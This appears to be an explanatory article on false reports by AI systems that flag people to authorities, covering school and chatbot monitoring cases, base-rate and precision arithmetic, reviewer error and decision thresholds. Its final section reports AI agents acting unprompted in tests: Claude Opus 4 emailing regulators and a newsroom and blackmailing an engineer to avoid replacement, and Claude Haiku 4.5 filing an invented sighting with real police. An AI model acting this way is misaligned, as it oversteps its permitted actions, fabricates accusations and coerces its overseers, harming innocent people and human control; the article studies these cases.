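# False accusations by AI systems that report wrongdoing

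## What it means for an AI system to report someone

Several kinds of AI system report people as possible wrongdoers to someone who can act against them. Companies that run chatbots pass some conversations to the police. Software on school laptops flags pupils to their schools, and at least one AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as email, web forms or files) has sent the police a tip without being asked. Some of the people reported have done nothing wrong. In Fairfield County, Connecticut, three police officers rang a family's doorbell around midnight and asked to see the 17-year-old daughter, whom monitoring software had marked as at urgent risk of harming herself. According to Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students*, the officers established within minutes that the flagged words on her school laptop came from a poem she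 had written years before. The visit left her badly shaken.

Nobody suspected the girl of a crime. But programs of this kind look for threats of violence as well as signs of self-harm, and either kind of flag can lead to police visiting someone's home. Journalists tend to use "alert", "flag", "report" and "tip" almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell where a case went wrong.

### Alerts, reports and referrals

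An *alert* is a flag that a system raises automatically and that no outside body has yet received. Staff may dismiss it or act on it inside the company, for instance by closing the account. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's chats about gun violence. The company considered going to the police, saw no imminent and credible plan, and banned the account, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). Van Rootselaar killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026.

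A *report* is a message that names or identifies a person as a suspected wrongdoer to someone with power to act on it. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT faces legal complaint after a user inputted their own name* describes the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who typed his own name into ChatGPT and read that he had killed his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The accusation was serious and invented, and it may have broken data-protection law, but it was not a report because ChatGPT made it to Holmen himself.

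A report can leave out the person's name. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, told the FBI about bomb threats that a South Korean user had typed, and Korean police then traced him to his home by his IP address, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI* (2026), a slanted account that draws on the Korean press. A report can also go to someone other than the police. Gaggle, which scans what American pupils write and search for on school accounts, sends suspicious screenshots to its own reviewers and, if they think the matter may be serious, "alerts the school" (Fortune, 2025). That alert is already a report, because a head teacher can respond by questioning the pupil or calling the police.

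In the United States, companies that find child sexual abuse material send it to a clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews it and forwards it to police. OpenAI, in its account of such reporting for the first half of 2025, notes that a report may include information about the user and the child as well as the material itself, and that one user can be the subject of several reports. The total number of reports therefore overstates the number of suspects.

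A *referral* is a narrower kind of report, one that a company sends to the police after its staff have reviewed an alert. The companies use the word in much the same way. After the British Columbia killings, OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government and promised direct contacts with Canadian police for cases in which it makes "a law enforcement referral".

A *false report* is a report about a person who did not do, and was not planning, what the report says or implies. For example, a company that sends the police a user's threatening message may truthfully claim only that the user typed it. But police read the message as a sign that someone may be about to get hurt, and the report can be false on that point. Whether a report is false is also separate from whether the reviewer was at fault, since a careful reviewer can be wrong and a careless one can be right by luck.

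### How an accusation reaches an authority

In the most common arrangement in the documented chatbot cases, a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) screens content first and human staff review what it flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a process. Automated tools, such as classifiers, blocklists and programs that match files against known material, flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because the tools may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. OpenAI says it applies this test flexibly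 because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack.

That flexibility probably catches some people whom a strict test would miss. It also makes reviewers infer more and rely less on what is written, and they are most likely to make mistakes when they infer.

People who have done the work disagree about how much the staff can find out. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times (in the article that The Star carries) that judging a threat takes research into where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem to have the means to follow through. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police rather than company employees should decide what is credible. Police can do things a reviewer can't, such as check whether there is a gun in the house, but they have to turn up to do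 it. OpenAI has given this as a reason for restraint. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, describes company concern about the distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. So a company that refers cases freely leaves more of the uncertainty for police to resolve at people's homes.

Human review also protects people only to the extent that reviewers examine the evidence themselves. People tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, which is called *automation bias*. A reviewer who opens a conversation because a program marked it as dangerous starts out suspecting danger, and so does the officer who hears from the reviewer.

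Software can also send its alert straight to an authority, so that the alert is itself the report. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a hypothetical example from earlier work in machine ethics, in which a smart house calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke from a teenager's bedroom. The researchers who devised it thought it unclear what the house should do. Without a human reviewer, no one checks whether the smoke came from next door or whether the police are the right people to call.

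The builder of a smart house decides beforehand what will trigger a call and who will receive it. Nobody makes these decisions in advance for an AI agent that contacts an authority on its own initiative. The model writes the message and chooses the recipient and evidence while doing some other task. Slavkovik and colleagues quote a definition of this behaviour by Agrawal and co-workers, who count any attempt by a model to send information outside the conversation "without explicit user instruction or confirmation for that disclosure". This definition is wider than "report" as defined above. It covers emails to a regulator or a company's own compliance team, which are reports, but also a model saving incriminating letters to a folder where they don't belong, which is not a report until somebody with power reads them.

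Any model that can send an email or place a phone call could in principle report someone, as a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly pointed out after the release of Claude 4. Its author believed at the time that the behaviour had not shown up outside research. That is now harder to maintain because, according to Freedom Bunker, an Anthropic model filed a fake homicide tip with the real Philadelphia police department during an automated test in July 2026.

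Researchers often call such reporting whistleblowing, but the word fits only some cases. Slavkovik and colleagues use the business ethicist Peter Jubb's definition, in which a whistleblower has privileged access to an organisation's information and discloses wrongdoing that the organisation controls. An AI agent that exposes its user's employer might meet this definition, but a chatbot company that reports a customer does not, because the organisation is accusing an individual. For this reason, Slavkovik and colleagues treat disclosures about a user separately, as exceptions to confidentiality, to avoid what they call "random snitching".

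### Four ways to be wrong

Sometimes an AI system reports an event that never happened, as with the Philadelphia homicide. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) describes another case, from October 2025, in which an AI-enhanced camera outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a crumpled bag of crisps in a student's pocket for a gun. Errors like this come to light quickly once a person checks, but in Baltimore County the people who checked were armed officers, who handcuffed a 17-year-old.

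A system can also report a real event but name the wrong person. Face recognition can match a shopper to a stranger's photograph, and a shared computer or stolen password can make one person's messages appear to be another's. This kind of mistake is harder to undo than a report of something that never happened, because the evidence that a crime took place is sound and seems to count against whoever the system named.

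In other cases the system has the right person and an accurate record, and the conduct is lawful. A parent photographs a child's rash for a doctor. A novelist asks a chatbot how a poisoner would go about it. Marple listed fiction, fantasy and researchers who invent threats to see how a chatbot handles them among the false positives. School software produces plenty of these. In one American district, Colorado Politics' *Students have been called to the office* (2025) describes how a principal summoned a photography class over suspected nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from the students' Google Drives, so it fell to those who had kept copies on their own devices to show that it was a false alarm. (Another student drew a flag for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".)

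Finally, a person may write a threat without meaning it. The South Korean user wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He told the officers who searched his flat that he had cursed at the AI as a joke because its answers annoyed him, and they found no explosives and judged him harmless. Unlike the novelist, he wrote the sentence as a threat, in his own voice, and in some places writing it may itself be an offence. This kind of error is also the hardest to establish. Finding a bag of crisps shows that there was no gun, but finding nothing doesn't show whether a person never meant a threat or meant it and then dropped the idea.

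### Why "not prosecuted" does not mean "false"

A report that leads to no charge is not necessarily a mistake, because a case can stay out of court for reasons other than innocence. In South Korea, the police were still considering whether the law on threats covers words that a man types to a chatbot and never posts in public. In Brazil, a man whom OpenAI had reported over messages about killing his son left custody because the investigation was running late. According to Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT*, he faced no formal charges at that point, but investigators were still examining his phone, and a court had ordered electronic monitoring. His lawyer says the conversations were never serious, but nobody has yet shown whether that is true.

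Prevention also makes false alarms harder to count. If police visit someone who was planning an attack and the visit deters him, the case looks the same as a false alarm because no weapon is found and no attack or trial follows.

A charge or a conviction doesn't prove that a report is true in every respect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes a woman whom Florida is prosecuting under a statute on written threats, and who says she was using Claude as a diary. It also mentions a Florida man who pleaded guilty under the same statute after OpenAI reported him for messages about killing his ex-girlfriend. His plea establishes that he made written threats, but not that he would have carried them out, which is what worried the police.

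An accurate count needs a third category for unresolved reports. A report counts as false when evidence shows it was wrong, such as an old date on a poem or a camera still of a snack. Counting every dropped case as false would exaggerate the errors, and leaving out unresolved cases would make the remaining figures look much more certain than they are.

### What a report can do to a person

Much of the harm arrives before anyone knows whether the report is true, and some of it comes from an alert alone.

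- Investigation: company staff or police go through someone's messages, old posts and circumstances, possibly without that person ever finding out.
- Police contact: officers come to a home or a school, sometimes with weapons drawn.
- Detention: it can last minutes, as in Baltimore County, or weeks. The Brazilian man spent 54 days in custody.
- Lost accounts or work: OpenAI bans a user's other accounts along with the offending one and tries to block new ones, which matters a good deal to anyone who earns a living through them. Users can appeal a ban; the company mentions no way to contest a referral.
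- Reputation: news outlets were quoting the Florida woman's chats before her arrest report had reached the court file.
- Exposure of private material: strangers read diaries and look at family photographs, and clearing one's name can mean showing them to still more strangers.

### Measuring how often a system is wrong

Four more terms help describe how often a system is wrong. The *base rate* is the share of the people or events examined that involve the wrongdoing. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged or reported cases that are real.

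The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many innocent people a system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged, while precision is the share of flagged people who are guilty. School officials in the district with the photography class judged almost two-thirds of the software's alerts to be non-issues. If they were right, its precision was a little above one third. That figure doesn't show how many pupils in real trouble the software missed, or what fraction of untroubled pupils it flagged.

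An officer who receives a report needs to know the system's precision, which is the probability that a flagged person did what the system reported. Vendors can't work this out from laboratory tests alone, because precision also depends on the base rate, or how common the wrongdoing is where the software is used. Flags from the same program, with the same settings, can be mostly right where the wrongdoing is common and mostly wrong where it is rare.

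## How the rarity of wrongdoing sets the share of false reports

Suppose a chatbot company has 100 million users, and 1 in 100,000 of them is planning serious violence. That makes 1,000 users who are planning violence and 99,999,000 who are not. Over a year, the company's classifier checks every user. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 900 of the planners and misses 100. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent users.

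An error rate of one in a thousand produces 99,999 false alerts among the 99,999,000 people who planned nothing. The company also has 900 true alerts, so its precision is 900 divided by 100,899, or about 0.9%. It has flagged about 111 people who planned nothing for every planner.

The classifier is right about innocent users 99.9% of the time. False alerts still outnumber true ones because there are about 100,000 times as many innocent users as guilty ones.

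### Precision from three rates

The same sum works for any system. Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Planners whom the classifier flags make up b × s of all users, and innocent people whom it flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the flagged planners as a share of everyone flagged:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A company with more users will flag more innocent people, but the share of its alerts that are false does not depend on its size. With the same classifier, a company with one million users would get 9 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so the same 0.9% of alerts would be true.

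The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (s / f)

Before any alert, the odds that a given user is a planner are 1 to 99,999. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag a planner as an innocent user (90% against 0.1%). An alert therefore multiplies the odds by 900, a factor called the likelihood ratio, and brings them to about 1 to 111. An officer who receives the alert has strong evidence against the person, but the person is still almost certainly innocent.

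A precision of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which would require a likelihood ratio of 99,999. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 111,000. For 90% precision, it would have to fall to about 1 in a million. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because catching every planner while still flagging one innocent user in a thousand would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

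A classifier's confidence score is easy to mistake for its precision. Techdirt describes engineers setting a confidence threshold, such as 95%, above which the system raises an alert. Suppose they tuned a gun detector on images, half of which showed guns. In that set, a score of 95% means the odds that an image shows a gun are 19 to 1. The odds started at 1 to 1, so the score multiplies them by 19. Where only 1 image in 100,000 shows a gun, the same score means a chance of about 1 in 5,300 that the image shows one.

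### The same arithmetic in computer security and lie detection

Security engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, with intrusion-detection systems, which watch a network's logs and raise an alarm when something looks like a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson asked how accurate such a system has to be before its alarms are worth answering. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day and about ten records per break-in, which gives a base rate of 2 break-in records in 100,000.

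A detector that never missed a break-in would then need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins, that share would fall to 58%, so sensitivity again makes little difference. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer on duty would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so around 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson then reviewed published results for real detection systems and concluded that at least some types were far from the false-alarm rate they needed.

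He also pointed out that when break-ins are rare, a detector that raises no alarm is nearly always right, almost regardless of how good it is. In the invented company, the classifier missed 100 planners among 99.9 million unflagged users, so an unflagged user has about a one-in-a-million chance of being a planner. A company could cite that figure as evidence that its classifier works well, but the figure is low mostly because planners are rare.

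The polygraph, or lie detector, is a closer comparison because its mistakes affect people. It records signs such as heart rate while someone answers questions, and US agencies have used it to screen their own staff for spies. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) analyzed a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test. A score of 0.90 is better than its committee thought polygraphs could achieve in practice. An examiner can set the threshold for failing so that the test either catches most spies or passes most loyal staff.

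| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare loyal staff | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

With the lenient threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies, and 39 of the 41 people it accuses are loyal. Passing everyone without testing them would be more accurate, at 99.9%. Overall accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure of a system that looks for something rare.

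For each case, the committee calculated a "false positive index", the number of innocent people accused for each guilty one caught. This is the inverse of the odds from the formula above. With the strict threshold, the index is about 200. The committee found that the base rate affects the index far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold does. The index is about 1,000 times higher when 1 person in 1,000 is a security risk than when 1 in 2 is, as the odds form predicts. The committee cautioned that its figures come from a simple statistical model and that readers should rely only on their order of magnitude.

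Language models have the same problem when people use them to search for rare events. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines a model that reads each day's news to find an event that happens on about one day in a thousand. He assumes that the model is wrong 1% of the time, either missing the event or making it up. On any given day, the model has a 0.099% chance of flagging a real event and a 0.999% chance of flagging one that didn't happen. About ten flags in eleven are false, and a person has to check every flag, which uses up much of the time the model was meant to save.

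### What human review adds

Companies such as OpenAI have staff review the classifier's alerts before anything goes to the police, which greatly raises the share of reports that are correct. Suppose the invented company's reviewers pass on 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. They refer 810 of the 900 true alerts and 1,000 of the roughly 100,000 false ones, so the police receive 1,810 reports, about 45% of which are correct.

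The classifier multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a planner by 900, and the reviewers multiply them by another 90 (90% divided by 1%). Neither step is good enough alone, but together they bring the odds close to even. The reviewers also miss 90 planners the classifier caught, so the whole process misses 190 of the 1,000.

If the reviewers are a little less careful and pass 5% of the false alerts, they refer 5,000 innocent people along with the 810 planners, and precision drops to about 14%. A reviewer who wrongly passes one harmless conversation in twenty may not feel careless, but at that rate the police would visit about six innocent people for every planner.

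Which of these figures is closer to the truth depends on whether reviewers make the same mistakes as the classifier. The only harmless conversations reviewers see are the one in a thousand that looked enough like a plan for violence to set off the classifier, such as a thriller writer's first-person draft or an angry joke with a real address in it. The words that misled the classifier could also mislead the reviewer. The 1% has to hold for these conversations, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. Testing reviewers on ordinary harmless conversations wouldn't show whether it does, because most people would reject nearly all of those.

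Adding a second reviewer runs into the same difficulty, because the 1,000 false cases that got past the first reviewer were convincing. Someone with the same training and written criteria, reading the same text, will probably find many of them convincing too. If the second reviewer passes 90% of the true cases and half of the false ones, the police will get 729 true reports and 500 false ones, which raises precision from 45% to about 59%. Telling the second reviewer what the first one decided would probably make the gain smaller still, because of automation bias. If the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, and the second also passed only 1% of false cases, the police would get 10 false reports with the 729 true ones, a precision of about 99%.

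Reviewers lack some information that rereading can't supply. Predicting violence is hard even for trained mental health professionals, and content moderators are not clinicians, according to a Fortune article (2026) on whether AI companies should have a duty to warn. Outside research of the kind that Yahoo's Sean Zadig described would help more than another reviewer.

According to the National Research Council, doctors occasionally screen for very rare diseases with imperfect tests, but either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a positive result is followed by a better test, which is usually more expensive or invasive. A reader commenting on Kucharski's essay gave the example of HIV testing in the 1980s, when laboratories used ELISA to avoid missing infections and the Western blot to identify ELISA's false positives. No such second test exists for the polygraph. The council's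 committee therefore advised agencies, if they used the polygraph for screening at all, to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against an employee.

Reviewers also get tired of false alarms. In the invented company they would read 111 harmless conversations for each real one, and a reviewer who dismissed everything unread would be right more than 99% of the time. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. So frequent false alerts can lead to missed wrongdoing as well as false reports. Automation bias has the opposite effect, making people more likely to believe the machine. A tired reviewer could plausibly do both, accepting whatever looks dramatic and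 skipping the rest.

### Many messages and clean tests

A false-positive rate means little until one knows what it is a rate of. The 0.1% in the example is per user per year. Suppose the developer had measured 0.1% per message instead. The chance that an innocent user gets through m messages without a false flag is then (1 − 0.001) multiplied by itself m times, so

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − f)^m

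If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an innocent user at least once is about 1% over 10 messages, 9.5% over 100, and 63% over 1,000, which a regular user might write in a year. If all 100 million users wrote that much, the classifier would flag about 63 million innocent people at least once. To flag only 0.1% of innocent people over 1,000 messages each, the developer would need an error rate of about one message in a million.

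This calculation assumes that each message has an independent chance of being wrongly flagged, but real errors cluster. Someone who asks only for recipes may never set off the classifier, while a crime writer sets it off every week. Fewer innocent people are therefore flagged than the 63 million above, but those people are flagged repeatedly. Ten flags on one account look like a pattern of behaviour, even though they may all have the same innocent cause.

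People planning violence also write many messages, and each one is another chance to catch them. One response is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all, because a user flagged by even a good detector may be no more likely to be a hacker than to be an ordinary user. With violence, the attack may come during the wait. Waiting also helps only if later messages give reviewers new information, which another chapter of the same thriller would not.

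Developers often can't measure rates as low as one in a million, and a perfect test result can hide a rate that is far too high. Suppose a developer runs a system on 1,000 harmless cases and it flags none of them. If the true false-positive rate were 0.3%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 5%. So a rate of 0.3% is just about compatible with the result, and only higher rates are hard to reconcile with it. The general shortcut is the rule of three: after n tests and no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

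The rule comes from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995). Their paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

For the invented company, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 false alerts a year and a precision of 0.3%, even though the system made no mistakes in testing. But that false-positive rate is an upper limit, and the most likely rate is lower. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a better single estimate when n tests have produced no errors. For 1,000 tests this gives 0.04%, which would still produce 40,000 false alerts a year against 900 true ones.

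The developer would need about 333,000 harmless cases without one error to show by testing alone that the rate is below 1 in 111,000, the point at which half the alerts would be true. The cases would also have to include the kinds likely to cause errors, because a million polite questions about cooking and homework could miss errors that a few hundred horror stories would expose. The same rule applies to an AI agent that contacted nobody in 1,000 harmless trials. If people then gave it a million harmless tasks a day, up to 3,000 false reports a day would still be compatible with the trials.

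### When most reports are true

Rare wrongdoing does not always mean that most reports are false, though people sometimes assume it must. More than half of reports are correct when the likelihood ratio (the rate at which the system reports actual wrongdoing, divided by the rate at which it reports innocent conduct) exceeds the odds against guilt. A system can meet that condition in more than one way.

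If a system's error rate is low enough, most of its reports can be correct even when wrongdoing is rare. In the invented company, this would be true of any system that flagged fewer than one innocent user in 111,000, even without reviewers. Cameras that compare passers-by with a police watchlist can reach high precision because a strict similarity test keeps their error rate very low.

Reports are also more likely to be correct when the people examined are more likely to be guilty to begin with. The National Research Council compared the same polygraph procedure in two settings. Among criminal suspects whom investigators already thought 50% likely to be guilty, a person who failed had an 81% chance of being deceptive. In a group of employees where 1 in 1,000 was a risk, the chance was 0.4%.

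The invented company could similarly check only users whom a relative, a teacher or another user has complained about. If 1 in 50 of these users is a planner, the odds start at 1 to 49, an alert multiplies them by 900, and precision is about 95%. But innocent people who draw complaints probably write more alarming messages than most, which would raise the false-positive rate. If that rate were 2% instead of 0.1%, precision would be about 48%. The company would also miss any planners nobody had complained about.

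The real base rate is also unknown. The National Research Council noted that nobody ever knows the base rate in screening, though one can put rough bounds on it. For example, the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Changing only the base rate in the example by a factor of ten, in either direction, greatly changes the share of reports that are false.

| Planners among users | Precision of raw alerts | After review that passes 1% of false alerts | After review that passes 5% of false alerts |
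|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 45% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 7% | 1.6% |

Most raw alerts are false in every row. The reports that reach the police after review may be mostly true or mostly false, and knowing that violence is rare isn't enough to tell which.

The base rate also depends on what counts as wrongdoing. The National Research Council observed that leaking classified information, including in "pillow talk", is probably far more common among government staff than spying. Likewise, far more chatbot users type a threat than plan to carry one out. Suppose 40,000 of the company's 100,000 false alerts concern people who did type something threatening. The same set of alerts then has a precision of about 41% if the company is looking for threatening messages, but 0.9% if it is looking for people planning to carry out a threat, so a precision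 figure is of little use without the definition behind it.

### How likely guilt has to be before a report is worthwhile

Even a report that is probably wrong can be worth making. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic answer. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, compared with leaving them untreated, and H the harm of treating someone who is healthy.

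For reports, B is how much better things turn out if the company reports a real planner than if it keeps quiet. H is how much worse off an innocent person is for having been reported. If p is the probability that the person is a planner, a report brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

p > H / (B + H)

or, in odds, when p / (1 − p) is greater than H / B. If a false report does as much harm as a true one does good, the company should report only when guilt is more likely than not. If a true report does 99 times as much good, a 1% chance is enough.

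The rule also works backwards, so the threshold someone sets for acting implies how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a company that refuses to refer anyone unless it is 90% sure is treating a false report as nine times as bad as a missed planner, perhaps without realizing it.

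The same method can score a whole policy by counting the true reports and subtracting the false ones, each weighted by H/B. Suppose the invented company decides that a true report does four times as much good as a false one does harm, so that each false report cancels a quarter of a true one. The careful reviewers, with 810 true and 1,000 false reports, score 810 − 250 = 560. The less careful ones, who pass false alerts four percentage points more often, score 810 − 1,250 = −440, so the company would do better to report nobody.

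A larger B reverses that conclusion. The less careful review is worthwhile if a true report does more than about 6.2 times as much good as a false one does harm, and most people would put the ratio well above that, since a true report might prevent several deaths. Similarly, according to Techdirt, designers of systems that detect infections often accept more false positives. At a ratio of 111 or more, even reporting the raw alerts is worthwhile. If the ratio is 500, the threshold is 0.2%, so a 0.9% chance of guilt is enough. The rule would then seem to require the company to send the police all 100,899 names.

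The model assumes that the decision-maker can't find out anything more before acting, but here reviewers can read the conversations first. The alerts that careful reviewers dismiss include 90 planners and about 99,000 innocent people, so each dismissed user has about a 0.09% chance of being a planner. That is below the 0.2% threshold, so the company should refer only the 1,810 cases that pass review. The average probability across all the alerts can be high enough to justify a report even when the probability for most individual alerts is not.

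B is also smaller than it looks, because it is the harm of a massacre multiplied by the chance that the report prevents it. Police may visit, find nothing and leave, or they may already have known about the person. If one true report in ten changes what happens, B is a tenth of the harm. B also shrinks as false reports accumulate, since officers who have driven to a hundred harmless homes will check the next one less carefully. Axelsson's point about operators applies to these officers as much as to reviewers. So a company can't use a large B to justify an unlimited number of false reports, because the false reports reduce B.

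H varies at least as much. It can be a short conversation with a community officer or armed police handcuffing a teenager, as in Baltimore County. The company that sends the report usually doesn't decide which happens. If police responded gently to doubtful reports, H would fall for everyone, and the company could justify reporting on weaker evidence.

Some of the disagreement inside OpenAI looks like a dispute over these two quantities. According to Mint, staff from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to review around ten cases and decide on criteria for referral. Both sides had read the same conversations, but the investigations team wanted to refer far more than the 15 to 30 cases a year that the company then typically sent, and the legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company has since moved much closer to the investigators' position. It made more than 200 referrals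 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, though that figure doesn't show how many of them were right.

The benefit and the harm also fall on different people, and the person harmed by a false report gets nothing in return. Adding the two together, as the rule does, is a moral choice. One can reasonably reject it, or give H more weight when the person harmed did nothing to invite suspicion. The National Research Council thought that elected officials or their appointees should make such trade-offs for the polygraph. Techdirt reports that vendors or agencies quietly set the threshold for AI systems that raise alerts about possible threats, and that the public often can't see it.

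## AI agents that contacted authorities without being asked

Most of the evidence on when AI agents report people without being asked comes from simulations with invented companies and crimes, but in July 2026 an agent wrote to a real police force.

### A drug company that did not exist

Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4, a document that describes the model's safety tests, covers how the model behaves when it can operate a computer as well as answer questions. In one of the company's tests, the model worked inside a fictional pharmaceutical firm and found evidence that someone had manipulated clinical-trial data. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, the model, without being told to, sent detailed documentation to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States; the Securities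 and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets; and a newsroom.

If the firm had existed, many people would have approved of at least part of what the agent did, because a faked trial can put a dangerous medicine on sale and regulators often learn of fraud from insiders. The message to the newsroom is harder to defend. A newspaper usually can't demand the original trial records to check whether the accusation is true, as a regulator can, and it can publish the names of the people involved.

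Because the firm in this test was guilty, the test provides evidence about sensitivity but not about the false-positive rate. A model that wrote to the regulator about every drug company whose files it opened would have behaved the same way.

To measure false reports, researchers would need an innocent version of the scenario, in which the same odd-looking data have a good explanation. Trial statisticians sometimes leave patients out of an analysis for legitimate reasons, such as a clinic giving them the wrong dose. If the note explaining this is in a folder the agent can't open, the agent sees the same files it would see if the statistician had done something wrong. Better reasoning wouldn't help it tell the two cases apart, but asking the statistician might. By the rule of three, a developer would also need about 3,000 innocent scenarios without a single report to show with 95% confidence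 that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The model also acted on invented documents. With a working email account, it would have sent the regulator a detailed account of a fraud that never took place. Invented evidence isn't unusual outside AI laboratories. Accountancy teachers write fake ledgers, security teams stage break-ins, and novelists keep research that could look like evidence of a crime.

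The harm from a false accusation depends heavily on whom the model tells, so counting how often models report is not enough. Slavkovik and colleagues describe WhistleBench, a set of test scenarios that Agrawal and co-workers built to measure how likely different models are to disclose wrongdoing unprompted. Their wide definition counts an email to the company's own lawyers as well as one to a journalist. For an innocent statistician, the email to the lawyers might lead to an awkward meeting, while the one to a journalist might end her career. A single rate that combines them conceals most of what she would care about.

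Another Opus 4 test gives reason to doubt that a model discloses information only for the public's benefit. The model found hints in emails that a newer model might soon replace it, and threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible. The Decoder reports that it did so in 84% of runs, even when the emails or instructions made clear that the replacement would share its values. This blackmail took place in an artificial setting and doesn't show that the drug-trial messages had a selfish motive, but an agent that can send information to outsiders can also misuse that ability.

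Results from tests like these don't transfer directly to the products people use. According to Anthropic, when it and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used the developer programming interfaces, not the consumer products, and each company relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. A person chatting in a browser with a model that has no email tool runs little risk that it will contact authorities. The risk is greater for a business that connects a model to its files and mail server, because that is roughly the setup in these tests.

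It is less clear why a model would do this. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* gives the usual explanation, that the model's standing instructions conflict in subtle ways. Developers tell a model not to help with crime and also to respect its user's privacy, and neither instruction determines what the model should do when it finds fraud. The standing instructions for Claude 4 were as long as a book chapter, and *Whistle-Blowing Models* expresses doubt that anyone could write such a document without conflicts. If that's right, developers can't fix the behaviour by deleting one bad line.

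### The tip to the Philadelphia police

In 2019, the Philadelphia police opened a website for tips about unsolved murders. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), staff at the department's Real-Time Crime Center would receive each tip and quickly send it to the Homicide Unit. The form lets people leave out their name and contact details, which makes sense for witnesses who are afraid.

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., the site received a tip from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The company was running an automated process in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then carried them out, and one of the pages was about an unsolved homicide. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* prints the message. In it, the model wrote that it "may have information", claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" around a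 street named on the page at about the time of the killing, and asked the police to get in touch.

The model reported a false sighting in a real homicide case. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect, so no one could have matched a description. The model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have got in touch. It copied the one accurate detail, the street, from the page.

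The message was a false tip, but it identified nobody, so it does not quite meet the earlier definition of a report.

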